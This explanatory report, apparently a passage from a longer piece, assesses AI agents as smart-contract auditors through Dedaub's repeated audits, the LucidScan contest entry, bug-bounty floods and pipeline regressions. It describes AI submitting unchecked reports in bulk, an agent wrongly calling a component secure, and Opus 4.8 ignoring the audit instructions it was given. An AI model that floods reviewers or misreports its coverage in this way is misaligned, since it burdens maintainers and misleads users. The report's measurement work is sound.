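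An AI auditor might catch some of these errors if it had the live settings as well as the code. The audit firm zkSecurity describes the first two known attacks on a kind of cryptographic proof system in live use, one of them a friendly rescue of about $1.5 million. In both systems, nobody had properly completed the initial set-up. zkSecurity says that audits usually leave this step out and that a very simple prompt detects the error at once, although such a prompt is easier to write once the error is known.

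For thefts that did exploit code, the evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken, who sees identical attempts on many contracts at the same time and thousands of contracts probed within minutes. Ajayi calls the pattern "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance", but an ordinary script can repeat an attack without a language model. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn, another security firm, argues that AI makes small thefts worth attempting because it lowers the cost of searching old code. The argument is sensible, and the scan of 2,849 contracts gives it some support, but it is still an inference.

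The $26 million Truebit theft is the favourite example of a theft that may have involved AI. BeInCrypto reports that Chainalysis found the same address had taken a small sum from another service, Sparkle, twelve days earlier, and concluded that the thief was searching contracts methodically, which a person could also do. Truebit is also one of the 12 thefts in Anthropic's May test, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could reproduce it. Anthropic's older models failed in eight attempts. The theft took place in January 2026, before either of the successful models was available, which makes it less likely that an agent found and carried out the theft alone. The thief may still have used an older model as an assistant, or one from another company.

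Nearly everyone who publicly links AI to the 2026 losses also sells audits, monitoring or investigations. They see more attacks than anyone else, so their impressions are some evidence, but they profit from alarm. AI has very probably made it cheaper to search old contracts, and thieves have probably taken advantage of that, but nobody has measured how much of the losses it caused. A better test, though it would still give only an estimate, would compare thefts from old and new contracts before and after the release of strong models, allowing for how much money the contracts held.

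### Robbed after an AI audit

There appears to be no documented theft from a contract that had passed an AI audit. The nearest case involves an AI as an author of code rather than an auditor. Moonwell, a lending service, lost $1.78 million in February 2026, and the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write faulty code that set the price of one asset far too low. According to the same entry, a human developer could have made the same mistake. Thefts after human audits are easy to find. Chowdhary's *Audited three times, exploited anyway* (2026) reports that THEO, for example, had passed audits by three firms before a suspected attack in October 2026.

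The lack of cases is not a sign that AI audits work. Projects advertise which firms audited them, but they have little reason to announce that an agent checked their code, and even less after a theft. A firm may also use AI tools in an audit it sells under its own name. Any of the projects robbed this year could have had a clean report from an agent without the public knowing.

The tests on past thefts are the closest substitute for a real failure rate. A developer who had run all eight of Peng's agents before launch would still have missed the flaw in four of the 22 contracts, and one who had used only the best agent would have missed about a third. Measuring the real rate would require a public list of AI audits made before launch, with the model, date and exact version of the code for each, and then enough time to see which contracts were robbed.

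## Eight human audits repeated by agents

A record of thefts contains only flaws that somebody exploited, while a professional audit report also lists flaws that the developers fixed before launch. Having agents repeat a finished audit therefore comes closer to testing them on an auditor's whole job. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes such an experiment at the security firm Dedaub, which published the results in November 2026.

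Dedaub took eight audits that its own staff had completed and had agents review the same code without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were in Solidity, one was in the language Move for a blockchain called Sui, and one was for another blockchain, TON. The projects ranged from a few hundred to more than 12,000 lines of code, and each audit had taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. Together, the reports listed 61 serious flaws: 8 critical, 14 high and 39 medium.

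The simplest setup was a strong model with one short prompt asking for an audit. Others gave the model checklists or had it sort through warnings from conventional scanners. The most elaborate were Dedaub's own pipelines, which map the project, search for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it. A separate AI matcher compared the agents' findings with the human reports. People then went through each agent's ten most severe findings per project and checked any rated medium or higher.

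### Two rounds, four months apart

Dedaub ran the experiment in June 2026 and repeated it with newer models about four months later. The table shows what share of the 22 serious flaws in the Solidity projects the agents found.

| Setup | June | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 23% | 45% |
| Median of all setups | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All setups together | 59% | 73% |

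The median setup found 10 flaws, up from 5 in June, while all the setups together found 16, up from 13. Much of the progress probably came from more agents finding flaws that only a few had found in June. A client who runs a single agent gains a lot from this, but all the agents together still missed six flaws, down from nine.

Mansouri points out that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each with a single prompt, beat the full pipelines from June. He also says that the gap between plain models and purpose-built agents is closing, but the evidence for that is thin. The gap shrank from 17 points to 15, a change of less than half a flaw on a list of 22. Dedaub had also repeated its heaviest and highest-scoring pipeline on only four of the six Solidity projects, so the pipeline's 60% and the plain model's 45% come from partly different code. Judged by the flaws it missed, the best agent looks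 slightly more useful than before. It missed about a fifth fewer than a plain model in June and about a quarter fewer four months later.

The heaviest pipeline cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. The Solidity projects averaged fewer than four serious flaws each, so an extra 15 points of recall means finding roughly one more flaw for every two projects. That is worth the extra cost for a contract that will hold millions of dollars, but perhaps not for checking every small code change. Both prices are far below the $70,000 to $150,000 or more that Hu and colleagues give for a human audit of a medium-sized DeFi project, but they exclude the time people spend reading the agents' reports.

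Each agent ran only once, and a single flaw changes a Solidity score by 4.5 points. GPT-5.5 found different flaws on each of its three EVMbench runs, so small differences between setups mean little. The doubling of the median is less likely to be chance because it reflects many setups, though all of them were tested on the same 22 flaws. Contamination could also have raised the newer models' scores. Dedaub publishes audit reports on its website, and if these eight are among them, those models may have seen some of the answers in training.

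### Medium flaws and an unfamiliar language

Across the eight projects, the agents together found 32 of the 61 serious flaws, or 52%. They found 6 of the 8 critical flaws and 11 of the 14 high ones, but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri concludes that AI catches obvious bugs but misses subtle ones, and says the medium flaws it misses tend to involve business logic, accounting or the project's own specification.

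Part of the difference may be due to the programming language. The Move project had 28 of the 61 serious flaws, and the agents found only 9 of them. The 19 they missed make up most of the 29 serious flaws that no agent found. Since only 5 of those 29 were critical or high, at least 14 of the 19 must have been medium. The agents may have missed them because they are less proficient in Move, and not because medium flaws are harder to find. Outside the Move project, the agents found 23 of 33 serious flaws, or 70%.

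In June the agents had found 3 of the 28. Mansouri takes the rise to 9 as a sign that developers now train models more on languages like Move and TON's. A general improvement in the models could also explain the increase, and one project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Mansouri argues that AI cannot audit a contract alone because an audit demands more than a bug bounty. A bounty hunter needs to find some serious flaw in some project, and agents are already good at that. An auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in one particular project and then judge whether it is ready to launch. Dedaub sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the results support it, because all the agents together missed two critical flaws, and one can be enough for an attacker to empty a contract.

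### Sixteen flaws that the auditors missed

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that were in none of the human reports. Dedaub published that number against its own interest, which makes it more believable. The table combines the findings of the agents and the human auditors.

| Severity | Found by both | Auditors only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 11 | 3 | 2 |
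| Medium | 15 | 24 | 14 |
| Total | 32 | 29 | 16 |

If a benchmark used the human reports as its ground truth, the agents would get no credit for the 16 new flaws. The auditors would have a recall of 100% because they wrote the list, so no agent could score higher. If the list were the agents' 48 serious findings instead, the agents would score 100% and the auditors 67%. Recall against one reviewer's report measures how far another reviewer agrees with it, so it can't show which reviewer is better.

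Scoring both sides against all 77 known flaws is fairer. The auditors found 79% of them and the agents 62%. The two were close on the 24 critical and high flaws, of which the auditors found 22 and the agents 19. However, the agents' results combine every AI setup, while the auditors' come from one team per project, and a client would normally run only one or two setups. On the other hand, the human reviewers looked at only the ten most severe findings from each agent, so they would have missed any real flaw ranked lower.

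A method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both the auditors and the agents missed. The agents found 52% of the flaws on the auditors' list. If they also found 52% of the flaws that the auditors missed, their 16 new ones came from a total of about 30, and about 14 are still undiscovered. The auditors would then have found about two thirds of all the serious flaws in the code. The true share is probably lower, because both sides find the easy flaws first. The flaws that the auditors missed are therefore likely to be harder for agents too, which would leave more than 14 undiscovered.

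An audit contest allows a fairer comparison because the organiser pools everyone's confirmed findings before scoring anyone. Hu and colleagues report that their system Heimdallr would at best have ranked 19th among 548 human entrants in a past contest.

Dedaub's experiment provides much less evidence about false alarms. On average, 4.5 of an agent's ten most severe findings matched the human report, and 1.1 were serious flaws that the auditors had missed. The 4.5 must include minor flaws, since it comes to 36 over eight projects, more than the total number of serious flaws that the agents matched. According to Mansouri, the agents had rated the remaining findings as low or informational. If this is literally true, no finding with a higher rating was false, which is hard to believe when nearly half of Heimdallr's reports were still false after a check by hand.

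### Audited and robbed anyway

Thefts from audited projects provide a second measure of what human auditors miss. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, found that by April 2022 attackers had robbed 23 of 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). The survey concludes that an audit makes an attack about four times less likely. That probably overstates the effect of audits, because a team that pays for one is likely to be more careful in other ways. Still, these figures include projects that nobody robbed, which are needed to judge whether audits help.

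Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) is less encouraging, stating that a prior audit did not predict who would lose money that quarter. NFT News Today (2026) describes six audited projects that attackers robbed in the first quarter, one of which had been audited 18 times. Many of these losses came from stolen keys, outside infrastructure, old code or changes made after the audit, rather than from anything the auditors had missed in the code they reviewed.

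Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, examined 135 DeFi incidents from the first half of 2026 and found public audits from before the incident for 68 of them. In 46 of these, the attack exploited something that no audit had covered. In 20, at least one audit had covered what was exploited, and the public evidence didn't settle the other two. The 46 account for 94.4% of the money lost by audited projects, or 72.1% if two very large incidents are excluded.

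So human auditors may have missed the flaw in up to 20 of these thefts, or about three a month. The number could be lower because a developer can ignore an auditor's warning or add the flaw after the audit. Nobody knows how many similar flaws are in audited contracts that no thief has examined closely, but the 16 from Dedaub's experiment suggest that there are many.

### What the THEO audits covered

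The THEO theft of 13 October 2026 shows how little the label "audited" can guarantee. THEO is the token of Autheo, a blockchain project that three firms, Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs, had audited. Software called a bridge moves tokens between Autheo's own network and another blockchain, Base. Chowdhary reports that somebody created 19 million unauthorised THEO on Base, probably through a flaw in the bridge, and exchanged them for about $1.76 million. The token lost 92% of its value within a day.

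Halborn's published review dates from January 2025, 21 months before the theft. Halborn assigned two engineers to one part of the blockchain's software, and they reported only two minor points. CertiK's *Autheo* (2026), from May, reports 51 findings, five of them major. But Autheo had built its blockchain by modifying a copy of an existing one called Cronos, and CertiK reviewed only selected changes and assumed that everything else worked. CertiK's *Autheo Smart Contract* (2026), from July, covers a single contract that releases THEO to its owners on a schedule, and excludes the coin itself.

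None of these three reviews covered the bridge contracts on Base. Autheo states that Halborn's audits also cover "bridge components", but it shows summaries only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement and full reports only to qualified institutions. Avelar Labs may also have looked at the bridge. The public therefore can't tell whether anyone checked the part that failed. Investigators had not confirmed the cause when Chowdhary wrote.

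THEO is thus weak evidence that three firms overlooked a flaw. If the cause lies outside the files they received, an AI auditor with the same files would have missed it too. But agents cost less than human auditors, so a project that can't afford a human review of its bridge, old contracts and live settings can probably afford to have an agent review them all, as long as someone includes them in the audit.

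### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit covers the code as it was on a certain day, so any later change can make it obsolete. Halborn recommends a new review within six months or after any important change to the code, whichever comes first. Hacken points out that when a project moves to a new version, the old contracts usually stay on the blockchain and may still hold money, but later audits, monitoring and bounties cover only the new ones. The service Thetanuts lost $2.1 million through a faulty calculation in an old contract that nobody had reviewed since its first audit.

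Many in the industry now argue that audits go out of date even when the code has not changed, because attackers get better at searching it. Dedaub's two rounds support this: the code and the human reports were the same in both, but a single prompt found twice as many of the serious flaws in the second round. Auditors had already reported those flaws, but the ones they miss are probably becoming easier to find too. The 16 new flaws are examples, since each was in code that a professional team had finished reviewing.

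zkSecurity makes the same argument about advanced cryptography. Its code used to enjoy an accidental shelter, because few attackers could understand it and simpler contracts often held more money. AI removes some of that protection by making difficult code cheaper to study.

The record of thefts fits this view but doesn't prove it. CertiK (2026) counted 204 thefts through code flaws in the first half of the year and found that a growing share of the exploited contracts were more than a year old. CertiK suggests that attackers are systematically going back over old code, but the number of old contracts grows every year, so their share of thefts could rise even if attackers picked targets at random. Hacken found no theft in the second quarter that investigators had firmly tied to AI. Halborn, CertiK and Hacken also stand to profit from repeat audits.

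The argument is still probably right, although nobody has measured how fast an audit loses its value. It gives developers a reason to repeat at least a cheap AI review whenever a much stronger model comes out, even if they haven't changed the code.

### Auditors and agents together

Dedaub's staff did the eight original audits before they began using AI. The experiment therefore compares people alone with agents alone, while many audits today involve both. Mansouri says AI now improves the efficiency and coverage of Dedaub's audits, but gives no figures. Mansouri also says an experienced auditor still directs a model better than another model does.

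Going by the table of combined findings, running all the agents after Dedaub's auditors finished would have raised the number of serious flaws found from 61 to 77, or by 26%. A single agent found an average of 1.1 new ones per project, which would add about nine across the eight projects, or 14%. These estimates come from combining separate lists of findings, so they don't show what would happen if auditors used an agent while reading the code, which might save them time or make them less careful.

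Nethermind ran its tool AuditAgent after 29 of its own manual audits, of projects averaging 725 lines of code, to check whether the auditors had overlooked anything. The tool reported valid issues in 62% of the projects and matched 30% of the auditors' findings, including 42% of the critical ones and 43% of the high-severity ones. Nethermind says that AuditAgent "accounted for 30% of all findings", which is misleading, since people had already found those flaws without it. The number of serious flaws that only the tool found would be more useful, but the 62% figure doesn't separate these from the rest. The results date from 2025, before the recent rise in recall.

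SRLabs, another audit firm, also uses AI only after finishing its own review. About 80% of the AI's findings are false, and auditors have to check each one by hand. The firm sees one benefit in the false findings because they keep its staff from ever trusting the tool blindly. That benefit may fade as the tools improve, because people tend to check less when a machine is usually right.

Another reason to run the agent last is that it may wrongly call a component secure, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a faulty part of Sequence. An auditor who has already read the code can't skip the component as a result, but the agent also can't save them any reading.

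No published trial appears to have measured which arrangement works best. Such a trial would have to give similar teams the same code and the same number of hours, some with AI and some without, and pool all the confirmed flaws before scoring each team. Equal hours matter because auditors who spend two extra days checking an agent's reports might have found just as many new flaws by examining the code themselves for that time.

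## An AI auditor in a public contest

Xue and colleagues entered their audit pipeline, LucidScan, in a public contest that ended in November 2026, and it finished third of 896 entrants. Nobody had published the answers during the contest, so the model can't have memorised them. Heimdallr's estimated 19th place came from a contest that was already over.

| Severity | Confirmed flaws | Found by LucidScan | Recall | Rank |
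|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 6 | 75.0% | Tied 1st |
| Medium | 64 | 28 | 43.8% | Tied 2nd |
| Low | 151 | 24 | 15.9% | 3rd |
| Informational | 229 | 16 | 7.0% | Tied 6th |

Only the 72 high- and medium-severity flaws counted toward the score. LucidScan found 34 of them, or 47.2%, the second-best total. No entrant found more than six of the eight high-severity flaws.

One of the high-severity flaws that LucidScan found appeared in only 13 entrants' reports. A currency pool moved its money to a new price range whenever the price crossed a limit, but nothing capped the combined effect of many moves in one transaction. Each move looks harmless alone, so a reviewer has to follow the contract's records through a series of moves to see the problem.

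The 47.2% is well below the 70.3% that LucidScan averaged on 13 test projects. Pooling all the flaws in those projects also gives about 70%, so the method of averaging doesn't explain the gap. The contest code may have been harder to audit. The contest's list of flaws was probably also more complete, because 896 entrants added to it, and that would make the lower figure more realistic.

Third place doesn't mean that LucidScan beat 893 human auditors. Many of the others probably used AI too, and some may have sent only a report or two.

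LucidScan won $1,136 from a pool of $50,000, or about $33 for each scored flaw. Contests commonly split the reward for a flaw among everyone who reports it, which would explain why third place paid so little. The prize would be poor pay for a person who had spent two weeks reading the code. It would cover many scans, which averaged $4.92 each in model fees on the 13 test projects, but perhaps not the staff time spent on the entry.

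### Divide, suspect, test

LucidScan works in three stages, which Xue and colleagues developed by repeatedly revising a simpler pipeline. The first stage divides the code. Agents read the documentation and comments to learn what each function should do, then group functions that share data so that one agent can examine them together. Another step recovers any function left out of the groups.

The second stage proposes suspected flaws by four routes at once:

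- Agents model the threats to each group of functions.
- They plan extra questions about the code, answer them separately and check that each answer fits its question.
- They compare the groups with one another.
- They work out the conditions under which each calculation holds and try extreme values.

The last stage merges the suspicions, removes duplicates and tests each one by putting concrete numbers into the code's formulas and citing the relevant lines. This is less rigorous than a working demonstration, which the researchers added separately for the contest.

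### Where a clue gets lost

Xue and colleagues use an invented vault contract to explain why a missed flaw is hard to diagnose. Customers deposit coins and receive shares. When a customer withdraws coins, the contract cancels some of the customer's shares:

Shares cancelled = coins withdrawn × total shares ÷ total coins, rounded down

Suppose the vault has earned interest and now holds 100 coins against 10 shares. A customer who withdraws one coin should give up a tenth of a share, but the contract rounds that down to zero. The customer can therefore repeat the withdrawal without losing any shares until 90 coins are gone. A more obvious flaw is that the vault never checks whether a payment succeeded.

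If an audit reports only the unchecked payment, the pipeline could have lost the rounding flaw at any of four points.

| Point | What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the code | Functions that change the same totals go to different agents, so no agent sees how the totals interact | Group functions by the data they share |
| Forming a suspicion | An agent sees all the right functions but stops at the unchecked payment | Ask further questions about the same code |
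| Passing it on | An agent notes the formula and the zero, but its summary mentions only a "precision loss" | Pass on formulas and extreme values word for word |
| Judging it | A later agent receives the full clue and dismisses it because rounding down favours the vault | Try actual numbers |

The mistake at the last point is easy to make. Rounding down favours the vault when a customer deposits coins and receives slightly too few shares, but it favours the customer on a withdrawal.

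All four failures produce the same final report, so a developer who sees only that report has to guess which step to repair. If no agent sees the right functions together, a stronger model won't help much, and neither will a second run that divides the code the same way. EVMbench scores don't show the cause of a miss either.

LucidScan therefore saves what each step reads and writes. When a flaw is missed, an agent looks for the step that received the clue but didn't pass it on. Xue and colleagues also allow for a fifth kind of failure, in which the pipeline judges a flaw correctly but omits it from the final report.

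This search requires a known flaw to trace, so it helps developers improve a pipeline on old projects but can't reveal what an audit of a new contract missed. Xue and colleagues don't say at which stage LucidScan lost the 38 scored flaws it missed in the contest. It may have found some of them before a later filter discarded them.

### Seventy-eight accepted reports out of 84

The organiser accepted 78 of the 84 reports that Xue and colleagues submitted, or 92.9%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 33% precision that GPT-5.5 reached on EVMbench with published audit instructions, because the researchers first checked LucidScan's findings against the contest's rules, removed duplicates and verified them with working demonstrations. They don't say how many findings they started with, and the acceptance rate would be the same whether the 84 reports came from 100 findings or 1,000.

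The rate therefore can't show how many false alarms LucidScan raises, how many real flaws the filtering threw away, or how much of the checking people did. Xue and colleagues treat the filtering as outside their paper's scope.

Acceptance is also a poor guide to severity. The 78 accepted reports described 74 different flaws, 40 of which were low severity or informational, so at most 38 of the 84 reports (45%) can have described a scored flaw.

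The rate does show that the organiser had to read only six invalid reports from this entrant. An AI auditor can therefore take part without burdening the judges, provided somebody checks its findings first.

Outsiders can't verify any of these results, because Xue and colleagues withhold the names of the contest platform and the project. They also don't say whether they entered other contests and did worse. Three of the eight authors work at the audit firm CertiK. The paper lists a fourth, Ronghui Gu, under Columbia University, but he is also CertiK's co-founder and chief executive, according to The Block's *'It's an unfair game'*.

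### A flood of reports

Other people submit AI-written findings with much less checking. The practice goes back at least to January 2023, when the crypto bounty platform Immunefi banned 15 people for reports written with ChatGPT, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto White Hat Platform Immunefi Banned 15 ChatGPT-Generated Bug Reports. Here's Why* (2023). The volume of these reports became a serious problem in early 2026.

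HackerOne, a large platform that runs bounties for all kinds of software, received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and 130% more than a year before. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of the surge to February and calls January the end of a "human-only" era. That can't be true of the whole industry, because some researchers were already using AI in 2025. In Wordfence's bounty for WordPress software, researchers said they had used AI for 16% of reports in late November 2025 and about 66% by April 2026 (*The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, 2026).

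Wordfence also publishes the outcomes of the reports it receives. The table compares its figures for December 2025 (Wordfence, 2026) with those for March 2026.

| Outcome | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 149 (20%) | 318 (19%) |
| Out of scope | 329 (43%) | 306 (18%) |
| Rejected | 198 (26%) | 748 (44%) |
| Duplicate | 83 (11%) | 346 (20%) |
| Total | 759 | 1,718 |

Rejections nearly quadrupled, but in-scope reports more than doubled. In-scope reports hardly changed as a share of the total, so the surge brought staff much more work but also many more useful findings. Two months of data from one company can't establish that AI caused either change, but they give reason not to treat the extra reports as pure spam. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* cites a similar warning from HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, who has seen a rise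 in better AI-assisted reports.

The increase in duplicates is also unsurprising. Lee explains that several researchers often run similar tools on the same public code and find the same flaws. Bounties for smart contracts probably get many duplicates for the same reason.

Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, says its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from people working in the traditional way. It blames novices who don't check what their agents write and automated systems that send reports in bulk. It also suspects some security firms of submitting thin reports from many fake accounts and using the verdicts, valid or invalid, to train AI. Bugcrowd and its customers would then be paying for the expert judgment that improves those firms' models.

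Sending a report costs almost nothing, while a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes judging a typical one, according to the software company Elastic. At that rate, the 1,400 reports that Wordfence received in March and did not count as in scope would take 700 to 1,400 hours, enough to keep between four and nine people busy for the month. (The real figure is probably lower, since staff can dismiss an obvious duplicate quickly.)

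The burden can be heavier for volunteers who maintain free software. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight unpaid hours to handle. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, closed its bug bounty after a similar surge in reports.

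### Making senders do more of the work

Contest platforms have responded partly by asking for more evidence. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* require a runnable demonstration for every high- or medium-severity flaw in Solidity code, unless the entrant has a strong record or the contest sets other rules. Entrants who rely on automated tools must provide more proof, and those who submit a lot of "LLM-generated nonsense" risk suspension. Requiring a demonstration shifts much of the work from the judge to the entrant, though agents can write demonstrations too.

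Under its *Disqualification Criteria*, CodeHawks disqualifies an entrant if more than 85% of their reports are invalid, for example six out of seven. Judging by precision on EVMbench, GPT-5.5 would stay within this limit without any filtering, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would exceed it, though it might pass in a contest that accepts minor flaws. CodeHawks also threatens to disqualify people who rely too heavily on AI, but a good AI-written report is hard to tell from a human one, so the limit on invalid reports is probably easier to enforce.

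To unlock Ethereum's bounty form, senders must destroy some cryptocurrency for each submission, with no refund. The charge barely affects someone with one solid finding, but it adds up for an agent that sends hundreds of guesses. It could also put off a beginner who has found a real bug but isn't sure of it.

HackerOne now verifies people's identities before they can submit to a paid bounty, and Bugcrowd verifies them after ten invalid reports. Bugcrowd also reviews anyone who sends ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend them for 30 days if they failed to check AI-written findings. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account after a ban, but they don't improve a person's first report.

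Code4rena itself scans the code in every contest with V12, an AI auditor from the security firm Zellic, and shares the findings with entrants, usually within two days. Entrants then can't earn a reward for reporting those flaws. This removes the incentive to submit what a comparable AI tool would find anyway, and it saves the prize money for flaws that V12 misses.

### Agents that read the reports

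Platforms also use AI to read the reports. Lee says that agents now process close to half of HackerOne's reports by closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates, and that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. With the help of these agents and extra staff, HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier, roughly matching the growth in volume.

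Elastic uses its own agent to review reports that pass HackerOne's filter. Kakavas says in *Agents vs. agents* that the agent costs about $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time, based on 3,300 real reports. A person still makes the final decision on each report.

An average like 85% can hide the most serious error, which is closing a report of a real flaw. The flaw then stays in a live system, and the frustrated finder may publish it or sell it. Wrongly passing on a bad report only wastes an hour of somebody's time. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it, but this helps only when the researcher notices the mistake and objects. Lee gives no count of real flaws that the agents have closed by mistake.

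### Contests without a crowd

Contests are in decline. Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close, and Immunefi is taking over its clients and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*. There is no clear evidence that AI-written reports caused the closure. Sherlock, whose past contests Hu and colleagues used, now labels contests in its documentation as deprecated and replaced by a service called Audit Engine, but in August it still listed contests among its services.

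In Audit Engine, AI auditors and invited researchers review the same code, and an AI system judges and merges their findings. Sherlock says that more than 200 people and systems took part in an early review, which covered software for the Polygon blockchain. It reports that AI auditors were among the participants that found the most flaws, but that no participant came close to finding them all. Sherlock sells the service and gives no figures for these results. They do resemble the outcome of LucidScan's contest, in which the second-best entrant found fewer than half of the scored flaws.

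Fewer public contests would also make AI auditors harder to test, because researchers would have fewer public lists of confirmed flaws that are too new for the latest models to have seen.

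## Updates that raise the total and lose a critical bug

Developers often change their AI auditors by rewording prompts, adding steps, installing new instructions or switching to another model. They usually judge a change by counting how many known flaws the auditor finds before and after it. Suppose an auditor found 60 of 120 flaws before a change and finds 65 afterwards. It may have gained five flaws and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 15. The total is the same in both cases, because

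Change in total = flaws gained − flaws lost

A silent regression is the loss of an ability after a change, without any notice, error or drop in the overall score. The auditor runs normally, its reports look as thorough as before, and its score may even rise. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating machine-learning models, calls such a loss on a single test item a "negative flip", meaning that the old model got the item right and the new one gets it wrong. One negative flip is weak evidence that a language model has lost an ability, because the same model can give a different answer on the next run.

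### A higher total and a missing critical bug

The clearest published example comes from the development of LucidScan, which Xue and colleagues revised over eight rounds using a second system, Shuttle. They tested each version three times on ten training projects with 79 flaws of medium severity or higher, so the maximum total was 237 hits. In the seventh round, Shuttle tried four edits together and the total rose by seven. Shuttle then removed two of the edits and ran the test again.

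| | Before the edits | With all four edits | With two edits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hits, out of 237 | 147 | 154 | 173 |
| Two reliable detections | 3 of 3 runs each | 2 of 3 runs each | 3 of 3 runs each |
| One critical bug | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

Shuttle detected the losses because it records where each detection comes from. In LucidScan, every suspected flaw has an identifier that later steps preserve, so a finished report shows which steps it passed through. Shuttle also records which steps each edit changed. If the new version finds a flaw through a step that only one edit changed, Shuttle credits that edit. If the new version misses a flaw that the old one found, Shuttle looks up the old path and counts a loss against every edit that changed a step on it.

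By this count, one edit had gained six hits and another had gained one. The other two, which rewrote how LucidScan compares groups of functions and merged some of the groups, each had a net gain of zero. The three damaged detections account for four lost hits, so if Shuttle attributed all four to these two edits, the edits must have gained about four hits on other flaws. Shuttle removes any edit that has no net gain or that harms a detection the old version made in at least two of three runs, and both conditions applied to these two edits.

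Xue and colleagues also tested whether an AI analyst would have made the same decision without this record. They gave one agent the findings, the total scores and the logs of the runs, and it adopted all four edits. An identical agent that also had Shuttle's record kept only two. In an earlier round, the agent without the record made the opposite mistake and rejected all three edits, which had together raised the total from 116 to 122. Shuttle's record showed that two of those edits had raised the total by 18 and 2 and the third had lowered it by 14. Removing only the harmful edit brought the total to 136.

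Over the eight rounds, Shuttle tested 40 edits and kept 21. All 40 were plausible improvements that had passed a review before the test. Three simplified versions of Shuttle, which had no such record and lacked some other features, kept revising without removing bad edits. Within four rounds, all three had fallen below their starting recall of 28.7%. The totals fell too, so these losses were visible.

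### The edits or bad luck?

Three runs are too few to be sure that the two edits broke those particular detections. The published figures imply that, before the edits, LucidScan found 38 flaws in all three runs, 11 in two runs and 11 in one. Suppose the edits had no effect, and each of the 11 flaws found twice had a two-in-three chance of being found in any run. The chance of missing a given one three times in a row is 1 in 27, and the chance of missing at least one of the 11 that way is about 34%. Two of the 38 reliable detections failing once would be even less surprising. Luck could also explain the recovery, because a flaw that three runs missed by chance will probably turn up again in the next three.

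The rise from 154 to 173 is harder to attribute to luck. Xue and colleagues give two totals for the version before the edits, 147 and 153, apparently from separate sets of runs. This suggests that totals can differ by six hits without any edits, which makes the original gain of seven unimpressive. A gain of 19 is much larger. Shuttle's record doesn't explain it, because removing two edits with a net gain of zero should have left the total near 154. The edits probably interfered with other steps in ways the record doesn't capture. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the record shows which edits a detection passed through, not what caused the detection.

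So the two edits probably harmed LucidScan, but it is less certain that they made it miss the critical bug. Either way, a developer who looked only at the totals would have adopted a version that had missed a critical bug all three times.

### More flaws, less prize money

A flaw worth thousands of dollars in a contest also counts the same in a total as one worth very little. Gao and colleagues tested each agent with and without published audit instructions. The table shows the prize money for the flaws each agent found in both cases, and how often it opened any of the instructions.

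| Model and harness | Flaws found, without → with | Prize money, without → with | Audits in which it opened instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 79 → 97 | $108,241 → $154,983 | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 47 → 50 | $39,183 → $76,037 | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 62 → 64 | $57,568 → $55,982 | 0 of 40 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 36 → 41 | $7,250 → $5,395 | 3 of 40 |
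| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 34 → 32 | $55,102 → $49,119 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 34 → 31 | $42,671 → $2,924 | 1 of 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 32 → 29 | $46,652 → $46,281 | 0 of 40 |

With the instructions installed, GLM-5.1 found five more flaws, but the total prize value of its findings fell by a quarter because the flaws it gained were worth less than the ones it lost. DeepSeek in OpenCode found only three fewer flaws but lost 93% of the prize value.

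Chance explains most of this better than the instructions do, since GLM-5.1 opened the instructions in only three audits and DeepSeek in only one. GPT-5.5 found nearly the same number of flaws in each of its three runs without instructions, but their value varied by about $32,000. GLM-5.1's loss was $1,855, less than 1% of the money available.

The audit with the higher count would still have given a user of GLM-5.1 a less valuable set of findings. Prize money is only a rough guide to harm, because all 120 flaws are of high severity and contests usually pay more for a flaw that few people report. But flaws with larger prizes still matter, because a human auditor is also more likely to miss a flaw that few people noticed in the contest, which makes an agent's help more useful.

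### Instructions that the agent never opened

Opus 4.8 had 83 sets of audit instructions available and opened none of them in 40 audits. Gao and colleagues discovered this from the session logs, which record each file that the agent read; the audit reports would not have shown it. Opus 4.8's count still rose from 62 to 64, so someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the instructions helped a little. This isn't strictly a regression, because the agent didn't lose an ability. But a team that installed the instructions to cover a particular kind of flaw would have wrongly believed that the agent was using them.

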